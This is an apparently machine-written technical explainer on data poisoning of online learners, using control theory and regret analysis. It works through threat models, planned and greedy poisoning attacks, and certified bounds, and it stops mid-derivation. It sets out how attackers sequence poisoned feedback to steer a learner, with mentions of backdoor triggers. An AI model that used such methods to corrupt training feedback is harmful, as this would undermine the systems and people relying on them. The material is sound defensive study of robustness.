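# Control theory and online learning for a learner updated under adversarial feedback

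## What does it mean to update a learner under adversarial feedback?

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Composer is an example of a learner, an algorithm that holds parameters and changes them by a fixed rule each time data arrive. A learner updates under adversarial feedback when some of the people or programs sending the data want to steer the result. Control theory and online learning both describe this situation. Control theory studies systems whose state changes over time in response to inputs. Online learning studies algorithms that repeatedly make a choice, incur a loss and adjust, without assuming that the losses come from a well-behaved source. Both can be used to prove limits on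 what a hostile sender can do, though they measure harm differently.

### The update rule and a learner with one parameter

Write θ for the learner's parameters, which may be a single number or the billions of weights in a language model, and z(t) for the data that arrive at step t. A data point can be a labelled example, a numerical reward or a record of which of two answers a user preferred. The learner computes its next parameters from the current ones and the new data:

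θ(t+1) = F(θ(t), z(t))

The update rule F stays the same throughout the run, so an attacker who can change only the data can affect the learner only through z.

The standard update rule is online gradient descent:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇ℓ(θ(t), z(t))

Here ℓ is a loss, a number that grows as the parameters fit the data point worse. Its gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets how far the learner steps in the opposite direction. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, describe this learner as perhaps the most basic in wide use. More elaborate optimisers such as Adam, which keep running averages of past gradients, fit the same form if the state includes those averages, as Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues point out in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer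 Programming* (2026).

The simplest useful case is a learner that estimates an average. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, use it to illustrate their theory. Take a single number θ and the loss ½(z − θ)². The derivative of this loss with respect to θ is θ − z, and gradient descent becomes

θ(t+1) = (1 − η)θ(t) + ηz(t)

This is the scalar mean estimator. Suppose the clean data are drawn independently from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so the correct estimate is θ = 0. The learner starts at θ(0) = 0 with η = 0.1. On the three clean draws 1.2, −0.5 and 0.3, it moves as follows.

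| t | θ(t) | z(t) | 0.9 × θ(t) | 0.1 × z(t) | θ(t+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.12 | −0.5 | 0.108 | −0.05 | 0.058 |
| 2 | 0.058 | 0.3 | 0.0522 | 0.03 | 0.0822 |

Each draw enters with weight 0.1, and its weight then shrinks by a tenth at every step, so the first draw has weight 0.081 in θ(3). The learner never settles on 0 because each new draw adds noise. In the long run, the variance V of θ satisfies V = 0.81V + 0.01, which gives V ≈ 0.053 and a standard deviation of about 0.23. A value of 0.08 is therefore ordinary, while a value of 1 would be more than four standard deviations out.

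### The four parts of a threat model

A claim that a learner is robust has a definite meaning only with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker sees, what it may change and by how much, and what it wants. The US standards institute NIST (2025) similarly classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of learning at which the attack occurs.

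An attacker may see nothing of the learner, or it may see the past data, the current θ, or even future data. Seeing the past data is often equivalent to seeing the current θ. For example, the mean estimator has no hidden randomness, so an attacker who knows θ(0), η and the past data can compute θ(t) exactly. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) gives the attacker the update rule, the initial model and every data point up to the present, but neither the future points nor their distribution. Many other papers assume a white-box attacker, who knows all of the data, the model and the training settings. Most real attackers know less. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) justifies the white-box assumption by arguing that secrecy is a poor defence and that adversaries can often reverse-engineer a system's parameters.

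What the attacker may change depends on the kind of feedback. In supervised learning, a data point has features, such as the words of an email, and a label, such as "spam". A label-flipping attacker alters only labels, and a clean-label attacker alters only features. Sosnin and colleagues treat both as special cases of an attacker who may shift the features and labels of up to n training samples by no more than a set distance. They also consider a stronger attacker, who may replace up to n samples. For learners that train on rewards, *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2018) describes an attacker who intercepts a reward r and passes on r + u instead. When the feedback is a person's preference between two answers, the attacker can report the opposite preference. The mean estimator receives only the number z(t), so the attacker can change only that number.

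The amount of change can be measured in several ways. A contamination rate ε is the probability that the data point at any one step comes from the attacker. Bose and colleagues use this measure, thinking of a population of users in which a small fraction are hostile. A corruption budget C caps the total amount by which the attacker may change the feedback over the whole run, and some papers cap the number of altered points instead. These measures are not interchangeable. Suppose the mean estimator runs for 1,000 steps against an attacker who always sends the value 2. At a contamination rate of 5%, about 50 poisoned points arrive at random steps and pull θ up to 0.1 on average. An attacker with a budget of exactly 50 points can save them for the last 50 steps, and θ then ends at roughly 1.99, because 0.9 to the power 50 is about 0.005.

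Either measure also needs a limit on each point. An unrestricted attacker can move the estimator from θ(3) = 0.0822 to 5 in one step by sending 49.26. Learners therefore usually have a feasible set of data points that they accept. Wang and colleagues study learners that drop any point outside this set, while Wang and Chaudhuri's learner moves such a point into the set. In both papers the attacker knows the set and stays inside it. Zhang and colleagues instead model an attacker who weighs the harm done against a penalty that grows with the size of each alteration.

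Finally, attackers can have different goals. An attacker may want to move the learner to a target model θ†, so it tries to make the distance between θ and θ† small. It may only want the learner to do badly, and push θ away from a good model. Or it may want one wrong answer. In one of Zhu's examples, the attacker cares only that the final classifier marks a particular future item as positive, so any parameters with that effect will do. A backdoor attack is similar, but the model errs only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. The attacker's goal need not be the opposite of the learner's. For example, an attacker who wants a recommender to favour one product has no reason to make the other recommendations worse.

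### Static, adaptive and clairvoyant attackers

A static attacker chooses all the poisoned data before learning starts. An adaptive attacker, which some papers call dynamic, sees the learner's current state and uses it to choose the next poisoned point.

The mean estimator shows why an adaptive attacker can do more damage than a static one. Suppose the feasible set is the interval from −2 to 2, and the attacker controls the fourth data point and wants to move θ as far from 0 as possible. A static attacker has to choose a sign in advance, say +2. After the three draws in the table, this moves θ from 0.082 to 0.274. If the clean draws had come out with their signs reversed, which was equally likely, θ(3) would be −0.082 and the same +2 would move θ only to 0.126. An adaptive attacker would see θ(3) first and send −2, moving θ to −0.274. The squared error would then be 0.075, compared with 0.016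 under the static attacker.

An adaptive attacker's advantage comes entirely from information that becomes available during the run. A clairvoyant attacker, in the sense of Zhang and colleagues, knows all the future clean data. If the learner has no internal randomness, this attacker can compute the learner's entire path beforehand and learns nothing more by watching the run. It is therefore at least as dangerous as an adaptive attacker that can alter the data in the same ways, and any bound that holds against it also holds against the adaptive attacker. Sosnin and colleagues can cover adaptive attackers while searching for a single worst dataset for a similar reason. They fix the initial parameters, the clean data and the order of the data, so the attacker has nothing to discover during the run.

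Two further terms from the poisoning literature, semi-online and fully-online, have shifted in meaning. Wang and Chaudhuri introduced them to distinguish attackers by goal. The semi-online attacker cares only about the final model, as when a company trains on a stream and then ships the result. The fully-online attacker cares about the sum of its objective over all steps, as when a price-prediction tool stays in use while it learns. Both know the whole stream in advance. In the 2019 paper by Wang and colleagues, the semi-online attacker still knows the full stream and may insert points anywhere, but the fully-online attacker knows only the past and can act only at positions set beforehand. The two papers' results for fully-online attackers therefore apply to attackers of quite different strength.

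### The same process as a control system and as a game

The update rule can be described equally well in control theory or online learning. Researchers in the two fields use different names for its parts and judge it by different criteria.

| Part of the process | Control theory | Online learning |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters θ(t) | State of the system | The player's move in round t |
| Data z(t) | Input | The loss function for round t |
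| Update rule F | Dynamics | The player's strategy |
| Attacker | Controller, or source of a disturbance | Adversary who picks the losses |
| Measure of harm | Attacker's cost function, or gain | Regret |

The attacker has two possible roles in the control column. Zhu treats it as a controller that chooses inputs to drive the state where it wants while minimizing a cost function, so finding an optimal attack is a planning problem. Poisoning a fixed dataset before training is the single-step case, in which the input is the whole training set.

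The attacker can also act as a disturbance, and the aim is then to limit its effect whatever it does. *Regret-optimal Estimation and Control* (Goel and Hassibi, 2021) describes two traditions. The H₂ tradition assumes random noise and minimises the expected cost. The H∞ tradition assumes that an adversary picks the noise and minimises the worst case. The central quantity in H∞ is the gain, the largest ratio of the size of the learner's error to the size of the disturbance in its data. The paper measures the error and the disturbance by energy, the sum of squares over the run. A bound of γ² on the ratio of energies is the same as a bound of γ on the ratio of sizes.

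For the mean estimator, let w(t) be the amount by which the attacker alters z(t), and let e(t) be the resulting gap between the poisoned θ and the θ that clean data would have produced. Subtracting the clean update from the poisoned one gives e(t+1) = 0.9e(t) + 0.1w(t). If the attacker alters one point by 1, the gap is 0.1, then 0.09, 0.081 and so on, and its total energy is 0.01/(1 − 0.81), or about 0.053. The disturbance has energy 1, so the ratio is also about 0.053. The gain is determined by the worst possible disturbance, and this calculation covers only one, so it gives only a lower limit.

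Online learning turns the exchange into a repeated game. Hazan (2019), in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization*, states the protocol: in each round the player commits to a decision, a cost function then comes to light, and the player pays the cost of that decision. The player's score is its regret, its total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight:

Regret(T) = Σ ℓ(θ(t), z(t)) − min over u of Σ ℓ(u, z(t))

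Both sums run over the T rounds. With squared loss, this is the guessing game that opens the textbook *Online Learning* (2019), in which an adversary picks a secret number and the player's loss is the squared distance to it. Over the three steps in the table, the mean estimator's losses are 0.720, 0.192 and 0.029, which total 0.941. The best fixed choice in hindsight is the average of the three draws, 0.333, which has a total loss of 0.723, so the regret is 0.218. A learner is "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice. Hazan points out that no such guarantee is possible if the losses are unbounded, which is another reason for a feasible set.

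The "adversary" in this literature need not be malicious. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) notes that the losses may simply come from a probability distribution. The literature also distinguishes adversaries by when they choose the losses. An oblivious adversary, which corresponds to a static attacker, fixes every loss before the game starts. *Quantum Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization* (2020) calls an adversary adaptive if it chooses each round's loss before observing the player's current move, and completely adaptive if it chooses afterwards. Against the mean estimator, it makes no difference whether the adversary chooses before or after seeing the current move, because the past already determines that move.

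Regret is easiest to interpret when the adversary is oblivious. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that regret loses much of its meaning when the adversary reacts to the learner. Regret evaluates the fixed choice u on the losses that the adversary produced in response to the learner's actual choices, but an adaptive adversary might have produced different losses if the learner had played u throughout.

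Control theory and online learning overlap, though they use different terms. *A Last-Step Regression Algorithm for Non-Stationary Online Learning* (2013) describes adaptive filtering, a branch of signal processing closely tied to control, as formally equivalent to online learning. Gradient descent on squared loss is called the "least mean-square" algorithm in adaptive filtering. Filtering researchers interpret the problem differently, usually assuming that a true filter exists and trying to recover it from noisy observations. Control theory also uses regret, but with a different benchmark. Goel and Hassibi compare a controller with one that knows every disturbance in advance, which is a much harder standard than the best fixed choice.

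### Certificates and attacks that failed

A certificate is a proved upper bound on the harm that any attacker within a stated threat model can cause. For example, suppose the mean estimator starts with θ between −2 and 2 and discards every point outside that interval. Each new θ is either the old θ or a weighted average of two numbers in the interval, so θ never leaves it. The bound |θ| ≤ 2 holds for static, adaptive and clairvoyant attackers at any contamination rate, and this short proof doesn't require analyzing specific attacks.

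Testing a defence against known attacks gives only a lower bound on the possible harm, and a better attack can do far more. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) examined five defences that filter out anomalous training points. None of the existing attacks they tested got past these defences. They then designed three attacks to evade the filters, in part by placing poisoned points close together so that a filter looking for isolated points would not flag them. With 3% poisoned data, the new attacks raised a spam classifier's test error from 3% to 24%. NIST observes that many defences in machine learning are empirical, meaning that they are used because they appear to work, and may fail against the next advance in attacks.

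A certificate and an attack are most informative together, because the true worst case lies between them. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) derived approximate upper bounds for learners that remove outliers before training, and each bound came with a candidate attack that often nearly matched it. The bounds assume that the dataset is large enough for training error to track test error and that outliers in the clean data have little effect on the model. Bose and colleagues compared their certificates for adaptive attackers with three kinds of attack on image classifiers, and the damage stayed below the certified level throughout.

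A gap between the bound and an attack's effect can mean that the attack is weak or that the bound is loose. Sosnin and colleagues distinguish sound methods, which never give a false assurance, from complete methods, which also recognise every safe case. The bound |θ| ≤ 2 is sound, but it is far above the average shift of 0.1 when the attacker controls only 5% of the steps. Sosnin and colleagues achieve both properties for small linear models by writing the attack, the training run and the final test as one optimisation problem and solving it exactly. Each guarantee applies to a single random seed, which fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data.

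## How would an attacker choose a sequence of poisoned data?

An attacker who controls several points in a stream has to choose them together, because each point changes the learner's state before the next update. Zhu writes this choice as an optimal control problem, with the attacker as the controller. Studies of simple learners show how much an attacker gains by planning ahead, and when watching the learner helps.

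### The attack as a control problem

In Zhu's formulation the attacker chooses z(0), …, z(T−1) from the feasible set to minimise

g_T(θ(T)) + Σ g_t(θ(t), z(t))

subject to θ(t+1) = F(θ(t), z(t)). The running cost g_t stands for effort and the risk of detection. It usually grows with the distance between the poisoned point and the clean point it replaces, though a constant cost of 1 per step also makes sense for an attacker who wants a short attack. The terminal cost g_T measures how far the final model is from the attacker's goal, such as a target model θ†. It can also be infinite for every model outside a target region, which turns the goal into a hard requirement. A tight feasible set may then leave the attacker with no solution.

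Poisoning a fixed dataset is the single-step case, T = 1, so the attacker has no intermediate states to plan around. The difficulty is in evaluating F. A batch learner, such as a support vector machine, returns the parameters with the lowest total loss on the training set, so evaluating F means solving an optimisation problem. The attacker's optimisation problem therefore contains the learner's, which makes it a bilevel problem. Zhu notes that control theory offers few ready-made methods for this one-step case. Optimisation researchers continue to work on it. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) applies global optimisation, which looks for the best attack overall, whereas a local search can stop at an attack that is only better than similar attacks.

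In a stream, each point updates the model produced by the previous points, so order and timing matter. *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control* (Bertsekas, 2019) gives an example in which a material passes through a row of ovens and the engineer wants it to reach a certain final temperature without using much energy. The material's temperature follows the same equation as the scalar mean estimator, with heat in place of data.

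The ovens' cost function carries over too. Take the three clean draws 1.2, −0.5 and 0.3, which lead the estimator to θ(3) = 0.0822 when η = 0.1. Suppose the attacker knows all three, adds w(t) to each, and wants θ(3) to be near 1. Then

θ(3) = 0.0822 + 0.081w(0) + 0.09w(1) + 0.1w(2)

Let the attacker's cost be 100(1 − θ(3))² + w(0)² + w(1)² + w(2)². Setting the derivatives to zero shows that each alteration should be proportional to that point's weight in θ(3). The best alterations are 2.14, 2.38 and 2.65, which bring θ(3) to 0.74 at a total cost of 24.3. Leaving the data alone costs 84.2, and altering only the last point costs 42.1. The attacker alters all three points because the cost of each alteration grows with the square of its size, and it alters later points more because each update reduces the influence of earlier ones.

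For longer problems, the general method is dynamic programming, which finds the best last input for every possible state, then the best second-to-last input given what will follow, and so on back to the start. The example is easy because the update is linear and the attacker's objective is quadratic. For most learners F is highly nonlinear, and Zhu warns that writing an attack as a control problem doesn't make it easy to solve.

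Zhu also notes that this formulation mostly leaves out a learner who responds to the threat. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) includes one, modelling a game between an attacker and a learner that trains on one task after another. The attacker's strength depends on how many tasks it can poison and how much it can change in each. With a defence that checks tasks against each other, the learner still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total number of tasks.

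### A known stream and a limited number of changes

In Wang and Chaudhuri's setting, the learner is a linear classifier trained by online gradient descent. The attacker knows the entire stream and may change at most K of its points. Its objective has no running cost, so it only has to choose which points to change and what to change them to.

Wang and Chaudhuri use gradient ascent to choose the new values. A point's effect on the final model is a product of derivatives, one for each update after that point arrives. A backward recursion computes these effects for the whole stream in time proportional to T times the square of the number of parameters. Choosing the positions is harder because there are too many sets of K points to try them all, so Wang and Chaudhuri compare three search rules. The incremental attack repeatedly adjusts the point with the largest gradient, and the interval attack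 searches for the best run of K consecutive points. The teach-and-reinforce attack changes a block at the start and then evenly spaced points along the rest of the stream.

The positions that the incremental and interval attacks chose depended on the learning rate and on the attacker's goal.

| Learning rate | Goal: harm the final model | Goal: harm every model along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, or falling as 1/√t | End of the stream | Start, or spread out |
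| Falling as 1/t | Start | Start |

For example, if the mean estimator uses a constant rate of 0.1, the last point has weight 0.1 in the final estimate, while a point 50 steps earlier has weight 0.0005. If the rate is 0.25/t instead, the first point has about 34 times the weight of the hundredth, because the later steps are too small to overwrite it. An attacker who wants to harm every model along the way has another reason to act early, because an early change can affect more of them.

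In tests on streams of 400 points, including handwritten digits and spam, the best of these attacks did more damage than flipping labels or inserting points designed for a batch learner. Learners whose learning rate fell as 1/t were the most vulnerable. Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that using the average of many recent models would help, because no single model would then depend heavily on a few points, but they do not test this.

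### Planning without knowing the future

Zhang and colleagues assume that the clean points are independent draws from a distribution P that the attacker does not know. At each step the attacker sees z(t) and replaces it with a(t). They model the attack as a Markov decision process, a control problem with random transitions that depend only on the current state and action. The state is the pair (θ(t), z(t)), and the solution is a policy, which assigns a poisoned point to every state.

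The running cost is the size of the alteration plus λ times a measure of how far the model is from the attacker's goal. The attacker minimises the expected sum of these costs, with the cost at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the gain. Bose and colleagues use a similar decision process, with a long-run average in place of the discounted sum, to prove upper bounds on the damage.

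An attacker that does not know P cannot compute the expected cost, but it can estimate P from the clean points it has seen. In the first of the paper's two algorithms, the attacker samples one possible future from the estimate and finds the best sequence of h poisoned points for that future. It sends only the first point, then updates the estimate and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. The second algorithm uses reinforcement learning to train a neural network that outputs the poisoned point directly. It learns by trial and error, so it needs no formula for the update rule.

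Zhang and colleagues also bound what the attacker loses by not knowing P. Let ε be the total absolute difference between the estimated distribution and P (an estimation error here, not the contamination rate), and let costs per step lie between 0 and C_max. An attacker who plans perfectly for the estimated distribution then pays at most

γC_max·ε/(1−γ)²

more than one who plans perfectly for P. The proof first compares the cost of a single policy under the two distributions. Every discounted total lies between 0 and C_max/(1−γ), so it is at most half that amount from the midpoint. One draw from the wrong distribution therefore changes the expected future cost by at most γε·C_max/(2(1−γ)). The same error can occur at every later step, and summing the discounted errors brings in another factor of 1/(1−γ). The policy that is best for P may thus look worse than it is under the estimate, and the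 chosen policy may look better than it is, each by up to γC_max·ε/(2(1−γ)²). Adding the two gives the bound.

The bound is very loose at the discount factor used in the experiments, γ = 0.99. It equals 9,900·C_max·ε, but no policy's total cost can exceed 100·C_max, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.01. For clean data drawn from a finite dataset, the paper shows that the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the attacker observes n points. With 100 distinct points and 95% confidence, the bound becomes informative only after about 1.4 million observations, whereas attackers in the experiments came close to the clairvoyant result after 1,000. The theorem does show that the attacker's ignorance of P protects the learner less as the attacker gathers data. It isn't a certificate, because it limits the attacker's disadvantage and not the harm to the learner.

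### Why planned attacks spend heavily at the start

Zhang and colleagues tested the attackers on a learner that uses soft k-means to track the centres of two clusters. Each new point pulls both centres towards itself, the nearer one more strongly. The clean data came from two normal distributions centred at −1 and 1. The learner's centres started at −2 and 2, and the attacker wanted them at −3 and 3, so it had to move them against the pull of the clean data. The discounted costs after 500 steps were as follows.

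| Attacker | Cost at T = 500 |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3643 |
| Greedy, minimising the current step's cost | 3372 |
| Planning 100 steps ahead | 1265 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1267 |
| Clairvoyant | 1256 |

The greedy attacker achieved 11% of the clairvoyant attacker's reduction in cost, while the planning attacker achieved more than 99%. Almost all of the benefit therefore came from taking later steps into account, and knowing the actual future data reduced the cost by only 9 more units.

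The planning and reinforcement-learning attackers made large alterations early, accepting high immediate costs, and much smaller ones later. The early alterations lower the cost of many later steps because their effect fades slowly. At a learning rate of 0.01, a centre loses at most 1% of its displacement with each new point. Once the centres are near their targets, the attacker only has to counteract the pull of the clean data.

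A rough calculation for the left cluster alone shows why the greedy attack fails. Moving a data point by 1 moves the centre by only 0.01, so with λ = 10 a greedy attacker shifts each point by about a tenth of the remaining distance between the centre c and the target −3. Clean points average −1, so the centre settles where c = −1 + 0.1(−3 − c), at about −1.18. An attacker who minimised the long-run objective 10(c + 3)² + (c + 1)² would hold the centre at −2.82.

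The same pattern appeared on ten real datasets, five with k-means and five with logistic regression, a method for two-way classification. In most of the logistic regression tasks, the planned attack's cumulative cost rose above the cost of no attack during the first 50 steps and then fell much faster. Planning 80 steps ahead matched the clairvoyant attacker on all seven datasets where the computing budget allowed it. On the other three, planning 20 steps ahead gave results between those of the greedy attack and the best attack.

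### Altering labels in a teacher–student model

*Attacks on Online Learners* (Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti, 2023) reaches a different conclusion about greedy attacks. It uses a teacher–student model, a simplified setting in which one function, the teacher, supplies the clean labels and the learner, or student, tries to imitate it. The attacker wants the student to imitate a target function instead of the teacher. For each batch of P inputs, the attacker chooses a fraction a, between 0 and 1, and moves every label that fraction of the way from the teacher's value to the target's.

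The attacker minimizes the mean squared gap between student and target plus C·a² times the mean squared gap between teacher and target. C sets the penalty for acting rather than a corruption budget, so a small C means a strong attacker. The relative distance d measures the result of the attack, and is 0 when the student matches the teacher and 1 when it matches the target.

With very large batches the randomness averages out, and for a linear student the best attack leads to

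d = 1/(C+1)

Margiotta and colleagues derive this with Lagrangian methods, but a shorter argument gives the same steady state. If the attacker keeps a fixed, the student eventually fits the altered labels exactly, so d = a. The long-run cost per step is then proportional to (1 − a)² + C·a², which is smallest at a = 1/(C+1). The student ends halfway from the teacher to the target when C = 1, and a tenth of the way when C = 9.

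The model also predicts a sudden collapse in accuracy. If the attacker wants every classification reversed, the target's weights are −w when the teacher's are w, and the student's weights are (1 − 2d)w = w(C−1)/(C+1). As C falls from 1.1 to 0.9, the student's weights change smoothly from 0.048w through zero to −0.053w, but accuracy drops from 100% to 0% at C = 1. (The paper's printed accuracy formula swaps the cases C > 1 and C < 1, but the derivation gives the order used here.) The accuracy of a logistic regression classifier for handwritten 1s and 7s collapsed near the same threshold, and larger image networks showed a similar transition.

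Smaller batches help the greedy attacker. For normally distributed inputs, Margiotta and colleagues find that it moves the average student to

d = 1/(C·P/(P+2) + 1)

With C = 1, this gives 0.75 for single points, 0.55 for batches of ten and 0.5 for very large batches. The average alteration a is 0.25, 0.45 and 0.5 respectively, so the attacker does more damage with less alteration when using single points than when using batches.

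A learner with one input x shows why. Its step is proportional to x², so changing a label matters most when x is large, and the greedy attacker sets a = (1 − d)x²/C. At the steady state, the average of x²·a must equal d, and the average of x⁴ is 3 for a standard normal input. Hence 3(1 − d)/C = d, which gives d = 1/(C/3 + 1), the formula above with P = 1. In a large batch, the attacker has to use one value of a for all inputs and loses this advantage. If it can choose a separate a for each label, it regains the advantage, and d = 1/(C/3 + 1) at any batch size. An attacker who can poison only a fraction ρ of each large batch, and doesn't account for the clean rest, achieves d = 1/(C/ρ + 1), which is about 0.09 at C = 1 and ρ = 0.1.

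### Why the greedy attack succeeds in one study and fails in the other

In simulations with linear learners, the greedy attack of Margiotta and colleagues did only slightly worse than the clairvoyant one. Much of the difference from the 2019 result appears to come from different definitions of "greedy". The greedy attacker of Zhang and colleagues gives the harm at a single step its ordinary weight. Margiotta and colleagues multiply the harm at the next step by an adjustable weight, which they tune by simulating the learner. For a linear learner with D inputs, the appropriate weight is D/η, roughly the number of steps for which a change in the parameters persists. In their simulations it was 50. Their attacker looks only one step ahead, but the weight accounts for the long-run value of moving the learner.

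The same correction would fix the greedy attack in the rough two-cluster calculation. Multiplying the next step's harm by 1/η = 100 makes the alteration ten times the remaining distance, and the centre settles at the long-run optimum of −2.82 instead of −1.18.

In the logistic regression task of Zhang and colleagues, the printed cost evaluates the current model, which the current data point can no longer change, so a strictly greedy attacker would leave the data unchanged. The reported greedy costs are slightly lower than those without an attack, so the experiments may have evaluated the next model instead.

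Other differences probably matter too. A linear learner's update is linear in the labels, and with quadratic costs the attacker's problem has a single best solution. In logistic regression, altered features change both the direction and the size of the step, and the learner hardly moves if it already classifies the altered point confidently. The logistic regression attacker also tries to reduce the angle between the model and its target, not the squared distance. Finally, Margiotta and colleagues measure costs after the learner has settled, while the 2019 experiments count them from the first poisoned point, when heavy early effort by the attacker matters most. Neither study varies these factors one at a time, so the greedy weight is only the most likely main cause.

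### When watching the learner helps

A clairvoyant attacker can do as well with a fixed plan as with any policy that reacts to a deterministic learner, because the learner's starting state and sequence of inputs determine every later state. Bertsekas notes this of deterministic systems in general. The clairvoyant attack in the two-cluster experiment was a fixed plan, and it had the lowest cost.

In the corresponding result in online learning, the adversary supplies all the data. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that the distinction between oblivious and adaptive adversaries is then irrelevant for a deterministic learner, because the adversary can predict the learner's behaviour. If the attacker only alters clean data that arrive at random, the distinction can still matter even for a deterministic learner, because the attacker can't predict the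 clean points.

The three-step mean estimator shows how much feedback helps in that case. The target is still 1 and the costs are the same, but the clean draws are now random with mean 0 and variance 1.

| What the attacker knows | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Only the mean and variance, with all alterations fixed beforehand | 31.3 |
| The current θ and clean point before each alteration | 29.8 |
| All three clean points beforehand | 29.6 |

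Each attacker's objective value would be 28.9 if all the clean points were exactly 0. Randomness in those points adds the rest of the total, and feedback removes about 60% of that increase. Feedback makes little difference to the total here because the noise is small compared with the distance the attacker wants to cover.

Ignoring fluctuations in the student's weights, the formulas for the teacher–student model with single points and C = 1 give the greedy attacker half the long-run cost of the best constant attack. The greedy attacker gains by seeing each input before deciding how far to alter the label. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) gives a general limit on such gains. Under fairly weak assumptions, the advantage of feedback over the best fixed plan is at most a non-decreasing function of the mutual information between the control inputs and the path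 of the state. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Feedback also helps the attacker when the learner makes random choices, because an adaptive attacker sees how the earlier ones turned out. A learner can remove this advantage by keeping its random choices independent. In a construction from *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019), the learner runs a separate copy of its algorithm for each of the T rounds, each with its own random seed, and uses each copy's prediction only once. The attacker then learns nothing from past predictions about the seed behind the next one, and the expected regret bound for oblivious adversaries also holds for adaptive ones. Zhu suggests that an attacker who doesn't know the update rule could use reinforcement learning to probe the learner, which it could not do with a plan fixed in advance.

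*Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) compares an adaptive attacker, who sees the whole clean sample before corrupting it, with an oblivious one, who must choose the corruption before the sample exists. It proves that a learner can cancel the advantage of seeing the sample by collecting a larger one and training on a random part of it. The larger sample need only be polynomial in the original size and in the logarithm of the number of possible data values. Some increase is unavoidable, since one test of whether a normal distribution has mean zero needs n points against the oblivious attacker but at least about n^(4/3) against the adaptive one.

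With infinitely many possible data values, the equivalence between oblivious and adaptive attackers can fail. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) construct a family of distributions that a learner can estimate when an oblivious attacker adds points. If the attacker sees the sample first, no amount of data makes the family learnable. They describe the problem as somewhat contrived. By contrast, *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) limits the adversary to a given class of data distributions and shows that linear classifiers are learnable online against adaptive adversaries exactly when they are learnable against oblivious ones, although the learner may converge at different speeds.

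## Which models can poisoned data reach?

A planned attack shows one outcome that poisoned data can produce. To rule outcomes out, a defender needs to know the reachable set, which contains every parameter value that some allowed sequence of data could produce. Control engineers call a system controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring it from any state to any other. This property is useful in an aircraft but makes a learner vulnerable, and Zhu suggests that a generic defence may be to limit the attacker's controllability over the learner.

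### The reachable set of the mean estimator

Without a filter, the scalar mean estimator is fully controllable, because one sufficiently large data point can move it to any value. Suppose instead that it accepts only points with |z| ≤ 3, starts at θ(0) = 0, and receives every point from the attacker. The attacker reaches the highest values by always sending 3, which gives

θ(t+1) = 0.9θ(t) + 0.3

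Subtracting 3 from both sides gives θ(t+1) − 3 = 0.9(θ(t) − 3). The gap to 3 therefore shrinks by a tenth at each step, and

θ(t) = 3(1 − 0.9^t)

After ten steps θ is about 1.95, and it never reaches 3. The attacker can reach any smaller value by sending a smaller constant, so the reachable set after t steps is the interval from −3(1 − 0.9^t) to 3(1 − 0.9^t). Getting within 0.01 of 3 takes 55 points, and each tenfold reduction in that gap takes about 22 more.

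A narrower filter shrinks the reachable set in proportion, but it also discards more clean data. If the clean data are normally distributed, a limit of 3 standard deviations discards about 0.3% of them and a limit of 1 discards about 32%.

The reachable set does not account for probability. At a contamination rate of 5%, the probability of ten poisoned points in a row is about one in ten trillion. The set also does not show how quickly clean data pull the learner back after an attack.

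### Sets that the learner never leaves

For most learners, computing the reachable set step by step is too hard. It is often easier to find an invariant set, meaning a set of parameter values that the learner cannot leave by updating on accepted data. If the learner starts inside such a set, the set contains every parameter value the attacker can ever move it to. The interval from −3 to 3 is invariant for the mean estimator.

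Bose and colleagues use an invariant set for a linear classifier, which predicts a label y of +1 or −1 from the sign of θᵀx. Let z = yx, the features multiplied by the label, and suppose the learner accepts only points with ‖z‖ ≤ 1. The classifier trains on the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − θᵀz), plus a regularisation term (σ/2)‖θ‖² that pulls the parameters towards zero. Its update is

θ' = (1 − ση)θ + ηz if θᵀz ≤ 1, and θ' = (1 − ση)θ otherwise.

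If ση ≤ 1, the learner never leaves the ball of radius 1/σ. Suppose ‖θ‖ ≤ 1/σ. The triangle inequality gives

‖θ'‖ ≤ (1 − ση)/σ + η = 1/σ

and without the data term θ' is shorter still. By induction, the bound holds at every step and against any attacker.

The bound is true, but it may be too large to be useful. With σ = 0.01 the radius is 100, so the hinge loss on an accepted point could be as high as 101, while the classifier θ = 0 has a loss of 1. Bose and colleagues used σ from 0.003 to 0.06 in their experiments, which gives radii from 333 down to 17. A smaller radius would lower the bound on the loss, but it couldn't guarantee any accuracy, because every ball around zero that contains a classifier θ also contains −θ, which makes the opposite predictions.

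Much of the slack comes from ignoring the condition θᵀz ≤ 1. When the data term is present, expanding the square gives

‖θ'‖² ≤ (1 − ση)²‖θ‖² + 2(1 − ση)η + η²

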